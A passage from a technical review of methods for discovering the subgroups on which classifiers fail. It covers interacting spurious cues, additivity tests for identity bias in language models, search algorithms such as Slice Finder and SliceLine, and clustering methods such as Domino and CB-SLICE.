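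Alavi tested this idea on pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues, including a coloured tint and a border. He measured how much each cue alone changed the classifier's score for each picture, then used those effects to predict accuracy when several cues were misleading at once. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. When he used eight cues, changing one rarely changed the classifier's answer because the others outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight cues.

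Developers with access to a model's scores may therefore be able to predict some severe combinations from single attributes, without testing every combination. But Alavi's cues were visually separate. A black ape against dark branches might be hard to see because of how the two attributes combine, and then their effects on the score may not add up.

### When fixing one cue makes another worse

Knowing only one of two cues can lead to a bad repair. Li, Evtimov and colleagues trained classifiers with Sagawa's worst-group method, giving it labels for the background, the object or both. The last three columns show the change from average accuracy, in points:

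| Labels used | Average accuracy | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Using only background labels shrank the gap for misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the gap for misleading objects. Using only object labels shrank the object gap and widened the background gap. The researchers called this problem Whac-A-Mole, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

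The table of evidence above suggests why. When only the object is misleading, the total is 1, and the classifier is right because the background helps it. If training removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 4 = −2 and the answer is wrong. When both cues are misleading, the same change raises the total from −5 to −2. Alavi proves that in his model, removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others. Consistent with this, UrbanCars accuracy with both cues misleading rose from 28.4% to about 40% after either partial repair.

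Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with a misleading background and a watermark. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.2% once he had dealt with both cues.

Methods that guess the cues from an early version of the classifier can also miss a cue, because a network may learn different cues at different times. On UrbanCars, the classifier's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time after one pass through the data, but only about 71% after two, when it relied more on the object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues did better by training several final layers, each on pictures with a different cue altered, and combining their predictions. This cut the gap when both cues were misleading to 5.9 points,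 but it required someone to identify both cues beforehand.

### Interactions in language models

Studies of language models often look for interactions between parts of a person's identity, and many report one if a combination fares worse than each of its parts. But separate effects can produce this result just by adding up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. It rates a Muslim woman higher on both by those amounts, which puts her further from the average than either group, even though the two attributes don't interact.

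Their alternative first fits a regression that gives every attribute value its own effect and has no interaction terms. It then measures how far each pair's average answers are from the regression's prediction. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the researchers keep the predicted part of each answer, randomly flip the sign of the remainder, and repeat the analysis 2,000 times.

On 150 artificial datasets with no interactions, the usual test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs, and the new test flagged 0.09. On datasets with planted interactions, the usual test found 32% of them after correction for its false alarms, compared with 84% for the new test. The usual test tends to miss interactions between attributes that have opposite effects, because the combination can then end up close to the average.

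Thirteen open models rated 10,000 fictional Indian people on traits such as anxiety and extraversion. In these ratings, the usual test flagged 7.1% of attribute pairs as interacting, and the new test flagged 3.0%. Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists, so the new test, though stricter, also flagged pairs that the usual one did not.

The same objection applies to *Compounding Disadvantage*, by Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026). They asked four language models to explain science and mathematics problems to students with different backgrounds, and found a gap of up to 2.55 school grade levels between explanations for the most and least privileged profiles. The gap is serious whether or not the attributes interact. But they say the effects "compound non-additively" because the combined gaps are larger than any single attribute predicts, and separate effects that add up would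 also produce larger combined gaps.

The answer scale can also make effects that simply add up look like interactions. The models in Rahul and colleagues' study answered in whole numbers on a four- or five-point scale. When the researchers rounded artificial answers the same way, about 3 of the 738 pairs no longer added up, although the unrounded answers did. A yes-or-no decision is an even coarser form of rounding. *HInter* (2025) looks for hidden bias by changing two identity words together and checking for changes that neither word causes alone. As with the misleading cues, two effects can produce such a change just by adding up to cross a threshold, but tests of single words would still miss the failure.

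Interactions can also weaken a bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a user's biased message makes a model show more bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, biased messages slightly reduced the model's bias on average, compared with neutral ones. The main exception across the eight models was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Messages of every kind tended to increase it, so the effect depended more on which bias the researchers measured than on which one the user showed.

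Rahul and colleagues checked their main findings by giving models four versions of the same fictional person. The darkness-and-rain question requires the same design. The check confirmed the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 open models. In 12 of them, it also found an interaction between caste and class, which the larger survey had too little data to test. The interactions persisted when the prompt was reworded, but their direction could change, so a developer who finds one should try several prompts before deciding which group the model disadvantages.

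## Algorithms for searching many combinations

A search has to find the right combination of attributes before anyone can measure whether they interact, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of tags. A list of 100 tags gives 4,087,975 combinations of one to four tags, which PRIME can check by brute force. A list of 1,000 tags gives about 41.6 billion. Several algorithms avoid checking most of the combinations, but some of their shortcuts can miss the worst failure.

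### What a search can safely skip

Researchers arrange the combinations in a *lattice*, a diagram with the whole dataset at the top, single attributes on the first level, pairs on the second, and so on. A combination's *parents* each have one attribute fewer, and its *children* each have one more. "Night, rain" has the parents "night" and "rain", and "night, rain, fog" is one of its children.

A combination's support is the number of pictures that have all of its tags. Adding a tag never increases support, because every picture tagged both "night" and "rain" is also tagged "night". If only 20 pictures have the tag "snow" and the minimum support is 30, a search over 100 tags can skip "snow" and all 161,799 pairs, triples and sets of four that include it. This rule comes from software that finds products shoppers often buy together.

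Pruning by support can remove almost all attribute values. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searched a day of advertising data with 192 million rows and 75,573,541 different attribute values, of which only 209 met the minimum support of 1%.

The number of errors cannot rise on the way down either. The error rate, however, can go up or down, as it does for the bicycle classifier:

| Photographs | Support | Errors | Error rate |
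|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Night, dry | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Night, rain | 200 | 120 | 60% |

A low error rate in a parent is therefore no reason to skip its children, and neither is a high one, although some algorithms skip them when the parent's error rate is high.

### Stopping at the broadest failure

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches tabular data. For each subgroup, it compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, with the average loss on all other inputs. A subgroup has to pass two tests. One is a minimum *effect size*:

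φ = √2 × (*L*(subgroup) − *L*(rest)) ÷ √(σ²(subgroup) + σ²(rest))

*L* is the average loss, and σ² is how much the loss varies between inputs. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The other is Welch's t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference:

*t* = (*L*(subgroup) − *L*(rest)) ÷ √(σ²(subgroup) ÷ *n*(subgroup) + σ²(rest) ÷ *n*(rest))

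Only the second formula includes the number of inputs, *n*. Slice Finder needs both tests because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a huge subgroup, while a large difference in a small subgroup can be due to chance.

The search starts with subgroups defined by a single attribute. It reports those that pass both tests and does not divide them further. It then adds attributes to the remaining subgroups, level by level, until it has found as many failures as the user requested. Chung and colleagues prefer broad subgroups because they are easier to understand and affect more inputs.

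The stopping rule can make the search miss a much worse failure. For the bicycle classifier, counting each mistake as a loss of 1, the effect size is 0.39 for night, 0.37 for rain and 1.46 for rainy nights. At a threshold of 0.4, neither night nor rain qualifies, so the search continues and finds rainy nights. If a user lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch more failures, both qualify and the search never reaches rainy nights.

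Slice Finder does better when no single attribute has an effect on its own. In the street-sign example, the model fails when the letters are about as dark as the background. Letter darkness and background darkness each have an effect size of zero when tested alone, so the search moves on to pairs and finds the failure.

Chung and colleagues tried Slice Finder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top five subgroups were each defined by a single attribute: married people, husbands, wives, and two groups that each had one exact amount of capital gain. There were 13,869 husbands and wives and 14,065 married people, so three of the five results describe nearly the same failure. If the model did even worse on some married people, such as those in a particular occupation, this search would not report it.

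Slice Finder can also use a decision tree, which splits the data into non-overlapping parts. The tree can be faster, but if two failures overlap, it finds at most one. When Chung and colleagues planted failures by flipping labels at random, the lattice search located them more accurately than the tree.

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) keeps the stopping rule but spreads the work over many computers. It also supports performance measures that are not simple averages over inputs, such as AUROC. To save time, it first checks the children of the subgroups that came closest to statistical significance. On census data, a full search of 63,861 combinations found 303 failures, while this prioritised search found 195 after checking 5,690 combinations and 258 after checking 10,784. The prioritised search was less efficient on electricity data, where it found 101 failures after checking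 2,859 combinations, compared with 317 from all 30,000.

Even for the full search, these counts leave out any failure that lies inside another significant subgroup, so they don't show how often the stopping rule hides a worse failure. Some of the counted failures are probably due to chance, since Liu and colleagues accepted subgroups of any size and used a threshold of 1% for tens of thousands of tests. The search order is also a weakness, because the single attributes of the street signs are far from significant. AutoSlicer would therefore leave the combinations that build on them until last and might run out of time.

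### Scoring size and severity together

SliceLine ranks subgroups by one score that combines size and severity. Chung and colleagues had considered such a score and rejected it, because users would not know how much size should count against loss. Sagadeeva and Boehm replied that Slice Finder's stopping rule might hide the subgroups with the largest errors. Their score is

score = α × (*e*(*S*) ÷ *e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* ÷ |*S*| − 1)

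where *e*(*S*) is the error rate in the subgroup, *e* is the overall error rate, *n* is the number of inputs and |*S*| is the subgroup's support. The first part rewards severity and the second penalises small size. The user chooses the weight α and the length of the list, *K*. SliceLine then returns the *K* highest-scoring subgroups, provided that their scores are above zero, the score of the whole dataset.

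Suppose that a model has a 5% error rate on 10,000 inputs. One subgroup of 1,000 has an error rate of 20%, and another of 100 has an error rate of 60%. At a weight of 0.9, the larger one scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the smaller one scores 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 99 = 0. Other weights give very different results:

| Weight α | 1,000 inputs, 20% error | 100 inputs, 60% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.8 | −33.0 |
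| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 9.9 |

With a weight of 0.9, SliceLine would omit the rare, severe failure because its score of zero does not qualify, but with a weight of 0.95 it would rank that failure first. The order changes at a weight of about 0.918, and the data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that value. The rare subgroup also barely meets the default minimum support, which is 1% of the inputs or 32 inputs, whichever is larger, and if the subgroup had only 99 inputs, it would not appear at any weight.

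The weight is easier to interpret as a share of the model's errors. A small subgroup scores above zero only if it contains more than roughly (1 − α) ÷ α of all the errors, which is 5% at a weight of 0.95, 11% at 0.9 and 67% at 0.6. The default in DataDome's *Sliceline*, a Python version of the algorithm, is 0.6, so a developer who leaves it unchanged will see only subgroups with more than two-thirds of all the errors. At 0.5, no subgroup can score above zero, because it would need more than 100% of the errors, and a developer could easily mistake the resulting empty list for a sign that the model has no severe failures. Sagadeeva and Boehm's pseudocode lists 0.5 as the default, although their experiments mostly use 0.95.

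SliceLine avoids scoring every subgroup by calculating the highest score that a combination could reach. A combination cannot have more inputs or more errors than any of its parents. Within those limits, SliceLine finds the size that would give the highest score. If that score is zero or less, or no higher than the lowest score on a full list of *K* subgroups, the search skips the combination and every combination that adds attributes to it.

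For example, suppose 150 of the bicycle photographs show fog and the classifier makes 10 errors on them. With a minimum support of 100 and a weight of 0.95, no combination that includes fog can score above −3.2, so the search can drop them all. For night and rain together, the upper limit is 11.8, because all 160 errors on rainy photographs might be on ones taken at night, and the classifier might have got every photograph in that subgroup wrong. The search therefore has to count the photographs that show both night and rain, and it finds a score of 6.1.

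SliceLine skips only combinations that could not have made the list, so its search is exact for the chosen weight, minimum support and maximum number of attributes. Slice Finder's stopping rule does not guarantee an exact search. When attributes are strongly correlated, adding another one barely shrinks a subgroup, so pruning by support removes few combinations. On two such datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the SliceLine search to three or four attributes.

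SliceLine is fast when pruning works well. On a census dataset, it searched combinations of up to three attributes in 5.6 seconds, and it never took more than 68 seconds without that limit. Slice Finder had taken over 100 seconds on the same dataset, but with a single worker, while SliceLine ran on a 56-core machine.

Developers who repair a model need to repeat the search after each change. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, speeds this up by scoring the previous worst subgroups on the new data first. Those high scores let the search rule out other combinations early. It finds the same result as a full search, up to about ten times faster. *CASPER* (2026) addresses the related problem of which subgroups to retest first after a change to a system built on language models.

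### From pictures to repairs

HiBug2, the image method with a fixed list of attributes, covers the whole process from naming attributes to repairing the model. To build the list, Chen and colleagues show pairs of images from the dataset to a multimodal GPT model and ask it which attributes differ. They also ask it for attributes likely to cause errors in the task, such as those that make one class look like another.

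The search then joins only subgroups that meet its ten-picture minimum. For example, "white, sitting" and "white, indoors" form "white, sitting, indoors". It removes redundant combinations only at the end. Unlike Slice Finder, it keeps adding attributes to a subgroup after finding that the model fails on it, and unlike SliceLine, it does not penalise small subgroups that meet the minimum. If the tags are correct, it finds every combination of the chosen length that has at least ten pictures.

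For combinations of four attributes, HiBug2's search was about 510 times as fast as brute force. Much of that gain comes from looking for a combination only among its parent's pictures instead of in the whole dataset. HiBug2 was about 7 times as fast as a simpler search that also did this. Tagging the pictures takes longer than the search, typically more than 95% of HiBug2's total running time.

Searching below every failure produces very long lists. Chen and colleagues found 1,086 combinations of three attributes on which a small classifier of five kinds of bear performed at least 20 points below average, and 11,357 for a small model that locates people's joints. They acknowledge that these are not separate bugs. When they retrained the bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on that subgroup rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2%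 on overlapping subgroups, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated ones. The gain on the teddy bears may be partly luck, because the researchers measured it on the dataset in which they had found the failure.

HiBug2 ranks failing subgroups by performance alone, so the smallest and noisiest can easily come first. Konforti and colleagues propose ranking subgroups by how consistently the model makes the same mistake and how similar the inputs are. They multiply this score by 1 − *e*^(−*N*/τ), where *N* is the subgroup's effective size and τ is a constant. This factor is close to zero for tiny subgroups and approaches one as they grow, so differences in size matter little among large subgroups.

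A dataset can also contain too few pictures of a combination for any search to find it. Chen and colleagues tried to predict such failures in two ways. One, tag substitution, takes a known failure and replaces one of its tags with the most similar tag for the same attribute. The other has GPT propose combinations from a description of the task, without any information about the model. These are the average drops in performance on the predicted subgroups:

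| Method | Classification | Locating joints | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag substitution | 7.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT's proposals | 18.4% | 27.2% | 18.0% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 64.6% drop to classification, but the results table lists it under object detection. The predictions were useful in all three tasks, although tag substitution did little for classification. The object detection result involves combinations close to known failures, so it does not show that the method can find an entirely new kind of failure. GPT's proposals are better evidence of that, because they did not start from the model's mistakes.

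To test repairs, Chen and colleagues added pictures from the worst subgroups to the training data. They compared the results with adding random pictures and with pictures chosen by HiBug, an earlier version of the method:

| Added pictures | Classification accuracy | Joint location score | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| Random | 81.7% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
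| Chosen by HiBug | 83.2% | 83.1% | 67.3% |
| Chosen by HiBug2 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 68.3% |

In classification, most of the improvement came from having more pictures. Adding random pictures raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and choosing them with HiBug2 raised it by another 2.2. The test set had only 250 pictures, so that 2.2-point gain, averaged over five runs, is five or six pictures. The object detection result is more convincing, because random pictures raised the score by only 0.4 points and HiBug2's raised it by 3.2.

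HiBug2 and HiBug differ in their attributes and tags as well as in their use of combinations, so comparing them does not show that combinations guide repair better than single attributes. A direct test would keep HiBug2's tags and compare pictures chosen using its worst single tags with the same number chosen using its worst combinations.

### One classifier, several reports

Applied to the bicycle photographs, with light and weather as the only attributes, the algorithms would give different answers:

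| Algorithm and setting | Failures it would report |
|---|---|
| Slice Finder, effect size of at least 0.3 | Night; rain |
| Slice Finder, effect size of at least 0.4 | Rainy nights |
| AutoSlicer, p-value below 1% | Night; rain |
| SliceLine, weight 0.8 | Night |
| SliceLine, weight 0.95 | Rainy nights, then night, rain and dry nights |
| HiBug2, at least 20 points below average | Rainy nights |

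Each of these reports is correct under its algorithm's definition of a failure, but only SliceLine with a weight of 0.95 lists both the broad failures and the severe one.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) can handle overlapping failures another way, by subtracting the highest score among a combination's broader versions from the combination's own score. If the score measured severity, rainy nights would keep 44 of their 54 points after subtracting the 10 for rain. A combination no worse than its worst broader version would keep none. Much like PRIME's minimality condition, this removes redundant results while still letting the search examine more specific versions of a failing combination.

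SubROC measures performance by AUROC and, like SliceLine, uses upper bounds to search exactly. Its basic bound is weak because if a classifier ranks even one negative example above a positive one, a subgroup containing only those two would have an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. The bound therefore can't rule out a severe failure in a more specific subgroup unless the score also gives weight to subgroup size.

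### The worst subgroup of every size

Choosing a single weight in advance is hard. *Divisi* (2025) describes a tool that instead lets people change the criteria and depth of the search as they explore. The tool gives quick, approximate results rather than an exact list.

*Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach and finds the most unusual subgroup at every minimum subgroup size (support). A subgroup is more unusual the more its distribution of an outcome differs from that of the whole dataset. The outcome could be a model's errors, although the paper's experiments use other numerical outcomes. A user can then see how severity changes with size and decide what matters, without first choosing how to weight the two.

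They assume that the data divide into regions, called *atoms*, within which the outcome always has the same distribution. They prove that for any minimum support, some best subgroup consists of whole atoms plus at most part of one more, so a search only has to choose among the atoms.

The subgroup with the highest error rate may not be a single combination. Suppose the four rows of the bicycle table are the atoms and the minimum support is 1,000 photographs. The worst single combination is rain, with an error rate of 16%. But a group made up of all 200 rainy-night photographs and 800 dry-night photographs has an error rate of 20%. None of the earlier algorithms could report this group, because they look only for inputs that share every attribute in a combination.

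AtomSD learns approximate atoms with a decision tree and then adds them greedily, because choosing the best set is computationally hard in general. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that AtomSD finds the best subgroup in real data. Even so, it had the best average rank across 19 datasets at a wide range of minimum supports, and it improved subgroups found by four other methods. A group assembled from several atoms may have no common cause, which is a drawback when repairing a model. In the bicycle example, the extra 800 photographs only bring the group up to the required size, and the severe failure is confined to the 200 taken on rainy nights.

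## Grouping errors first and describing them afterwards

The searches described so far combine attributes that a person or a tagging model has already named. Suppose a classifier misses bicycles when headlights reflect off a wet road. If there is no tag for reflections, even an exhaustive search can only find the failure indirectly, through tags such as "night" and "rain". Cluster-first methods instead start by grouping similar photographs that the classifier tends to get wrong. A person looking at such a group might notice the darkness, rain and reflections together, without having thought of any of them beforehand.

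### Similar pictures as nearby points

Cluster-first methods measure how similar pictures are using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that networks such as CLIP compute for their inputs. The numbers work like coordinates, so each picture becomes a point, and pictures with similar content usually end up close together. With CLIP, a program can also compare a phrase with a whole group of pictures. The groups need descriptions because the individual coordinates usually have no meaning that a person could name.

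Grouping by embedding alone would produce night scenes and beach scenes whether or not the classifier fails on them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore group pictures by three things at once: the embedding *z*, the correct label *y* and the classifier's answer *ŷ*. They use a *mixture model*, which treats the dataset as a blend of groups. Each group has a typical embedding, a spread around it, and its own proportions of labels and answers. For one picture, the model's fit is

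fit = Σ P(group) × P(*z* | group) × [P(*y* | group) × P(*ŷ* | group)]^γ

where the sum covers all the groups. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning pictures to groups and updating the groups, to maximise the total of the logarithms of these fits. The setting γ controls how much the mistakes matter. At zero, Domino would group pictures purely by content. At a very high value, it would sort them by label and answer and almost ignore what they show.

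To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its pictures and subtracts the average for the most common class in the group. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference. The subtraction keeps "bird" from being the best match for every group of birds. But Domino can only use phrases on the list, so it could put rainy nights in a group of their own without anyone suggesting the combination, and then describe the group only as "rain" because no phrase on the list covered both.

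Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known failure, using celebrity portraits, ImageNet pictures, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created each failure by making a subgroup rare, correlating an attribute with the label, or mislabeling some of a subgroup's examples. Domino identified the planted subgroup in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

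Their main measure, *precision at 10*, is the share of the ten most typical pictures in a discovered group that belong to the planted subgroup. On natural images with rare or mislabelled subgroups, Domino averaged 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method. On subgroups created by correlations, however, it scored lower than a trivial method that groups pictures by correct label and classifier's answer. This is probably because a strong correlation causes most of the mistakes in a class, so the mistakes already form the planted subgroup without further sorting.

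The descriptions were less reliable than the groups. For natural images, the phrase Domino ranked first was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure, and its top ten phrases included a correct one in 49% to 57%.

### One direction for each class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a simpler tool. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the original classifier will get a picture right. It gives each picture a score,

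score = *w* · *z* + *b*

where *w* is a direction in the embedding space and *b* is a constant. Pictures with very negative scores are the ones it expects to be hard. If these predictions are also accurate on held-out pictures, the mistakes follow a consistent pattern.

The direction can be described without averaging any pictures. One can compare a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", with a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The difference between their embeddings represents the moustache, and its score shows whether moustaches are associated with mistakes.

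Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones in a version of CelebA where most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the pictures but 89% of those the linear classifier flagged as likely mistakes. In another test, they made one subclass rare in each of 20 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The caption for the rare subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes. This task was easier than Domino's because each class had only five candidate captions, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

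On CIFAR-10, a similar collection, the researchers didn't plant a failure. Their method identified white cats on grass as hard for a classifier trained on a fifth of the data, and brown cats as easy. Cluster-first methods are meant to find such combinations, since nobody had proposed "white" or "grass" beforehand. But the result doesn't show that the failure needs both attributes. A linear score is a sum, so if white fur and grass each made cats a little harder to recognise, white cats on grass would have the most extreme scores even without an interaction.

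A single direction could also miss the street-sign failure, in which signs are hard to read when the letters and background are both dark or both light. If the embedding encoded only the brightness of the letters and the brightness of the background, no straight boundary would separate both kinds of hard sign from the easy ones. A single direction would work if the embedding also encoded contrast. A mixture model could put the two kinds of hard sign in separate groups in either case.

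### Several groups, or several attributes

A classifier can fail on a single class in several unrelated ways, and one direction per class can't represent them separately. To address this, *FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, first trains a deliberately limited copy of the classifier, which learns the easy misleading cue and little else. The copy is confidently wrong about pictures that contradict the cue, which makes them stand out. A separate mixture model for each class then sorts the pictures into 36 groups, using their CLIP embeddings and the copy's outputs.

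The main test uses NICO++, in which six kinds of thing appear in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Each kind mostly appears in one context, which leaves five rare contexts per class and 30 failing subgroups in all. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24–0.27 |
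| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56–0.62 |

The low score of 0.19 is close to the maximum of 0.20 for a method that returns one group per class, because the group's top ten pictures have to be shared among five failing subgroups. Domino had no such limit, so its low score is stronger evidence of poor performance. FACTS also found more of each subgroup than Domino did, although its average recall was still only 0.34 when the correlation was strongest.

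Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, look for several directions instead of several clusters. Their method, DIM, collects facts about the classifier's response to each picture, such as its loss and whether its answer was right. It then finds the direction *w* in the embeddings and the direction *h* in these facts *m* that vary together most strongly:

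maximise the average of (*w* · *z*) × (*h* · *m*)

DIM subtracts what these directions explain and repeats the search on the remainder. It then assigns each held-out picture to the direction on which that picture scores highest, and reports the groups with the lowest accuracy.

In CIFAR-100, for example, a classifier was 54.6% accurate on aquatic mammals but only 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. DIM detected 57.5% of such weak subclasses, compared with 45% for failure directions and 35% for Domino. These results are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would find 40% if the test asked for the two weakest of the five subclasses in each class, as the set-up suggests. A version of DIM that ignored the classifier's responses when choosing directions still found 52.5%.

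Finding several failing groups is different from finding one group defined by several attributes. A classifier that fails in fog and also fails in snow has two failing groups with one attribute each, while the bicycle classifier's failure on rainy nights is one group with two attributes. FACTS and DIM make progress on finding several groups. Yenamandra and colleagues assume that each picture has at most one misleading attribute, which rules out the UrbanCars pictures where both the background and the object mislead. Zhang and colleagues compare their groups with subclasses that each have a single name, such as "beaver". Either method might happen to isolate rainy nights, but neither checks whether the failure requires both rain and darkness.

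### Whether the descriptions fit

All these methods assume that pictures with the same attributes have embeddings that are close together. Rezaei and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where human annotators had recorded the attributes of each face. Two pictures that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time. The figure would be 50% if shared attributes made no difference to distance, so the embeddings reflect them only loosely. Clustering can therefore split one nameable subgroup across several groups, or form a group whose members share no nameable attribute.

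The test is somewhat harsh, because two random celebrity portraits also often share several attributes. It also counts all attributes equally, while a cluster-first method only needs to group pictures by the attributes behind a particular failure. Still, it gives a good reason to check a group's description before trusting it.

Konforti and colleagues used Domino to describe a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, and its top phrases included "man". That may accurately describe what the pictures resemble in CLIP's space, but a developer who took it literally would look for the problem among men.

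People can also describe the groups, and Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied how well they do it in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They formed 20 groups with Domino, 20 with another cluster-first method called PlaneSpot, and 20 by picking misclassified photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students saw 12 groups each, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, a student looked at 20 photographs, described where the network seemed to fail, and marked the photographs that matched the description.

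This produced 180 hypotheses, which the researchers tested on photographs matching the descriptions. Finding every match in the dataset would have taken too long, so they had CLIP rank the photographs by similarity to each description and labelled up to 40 matches by hand. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the matches was more than 20 points below accuracy on typical photographs of the object. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matches. Descriptions that combine several attributes match fewer photographs, so the study may have excluded these descriptions more often.

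| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes was not statistically significant, even though its groups fitted their descriptions as well as Domino's did. How well a group fitted its description barely predicted whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

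Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods favour mistakes when they form groups. For example, one method might show a developer 20 photographs of bicycles on dry nights, 15 of which the classifier had missed. The description "night, dry" would fit all 20, but the bicycle classifier is 90% accurate on dry nights. The group would contain 15 of the classifier's 180 mistakes in those conditions and only 5 of its 1,620 successes.

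The students also often disagreed with each other. Three students described each Domino and PlaneSpot group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, such as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

The obvious remedy is to test a description on every matching input before acting on it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) do this for text in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, using a language model to label a whole dataset by any criterion the user writes. Suppose a developer suspects a toxicity filter of wrongly flagging comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that never use those words. The language model can find more of them, but in the paper's example it also includes a comment about politics in Turkey. Whether that comment belongs depends on what the developer meant, so someone still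 has to read a sample of the matches.

### Grouping by what the classifier thinks it sees

Instead of CLIP embeddings, Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, uses the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts on its way to choosing a class. It takes only the misclassified pictures and first works out which concepts matter to the mistakes. It switches each concept off and on and measures how far the class probabilities move:

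effect = (1 − *c*) × *D*(off) + *c* × *D*(on)

Here *c* is the probability that the network gave the concept, and *D* measures how much the class probabilities change. CB-SLICE keeps the most influential concepts for each class and groups the pictures by the network's scores for those concepts. Two extra terms in the fitting procedure favor groups whose pictures share both true and predicted concepts.

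The description consists of the concepts that most affect whether a picture belongs to the group, and whether the network predicted each one correctly. It can therefore be a combination that includes absent or misperceived concepts, such as landbirds near a lake that the network wrongly judged to be medium-sized. In the digit-adding task, CB-SLICE found a group in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had planted. In CelebA, it found blond men without big noses, who made up about 1.5% of the pictures, compared with about 22% for the matching women. As with the uncoloured pairs of ones, the network had recognised all the key concepts, so the rarity of the combination is the likely cause. However, CB-SLICE has no equivalent of PRIME's minimality condition, so nose size may be irrelevant to the failure.

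The benchmark measured both the ten most typical pictures in a group and the whole group. These are the shares that belonged to the planted subgroup, for one version of the concept bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole group | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
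| Adding digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

Domino's groups look much worse beyond the first ten pictures. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from leaving out correctly classified pictures, since mistakes concentrate in the planted subgroups. But a group of only mistakes doesn't show how often the network succeeds on similar pictures, so its description needs the same check as the students' hypotheses.

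### Writing the hypotheses first

*GH-ESD* describes a method that starts with hypotheses in full sentences and then looks for matching errors. The method is for object detectors, which locate each object in a picture. One set of hypotheses comes from a language model that is given only the task and might produce "bicycle lying on the ground". Another comes from captions of regions in the actual pictures. Full sentences can express relationships, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck.

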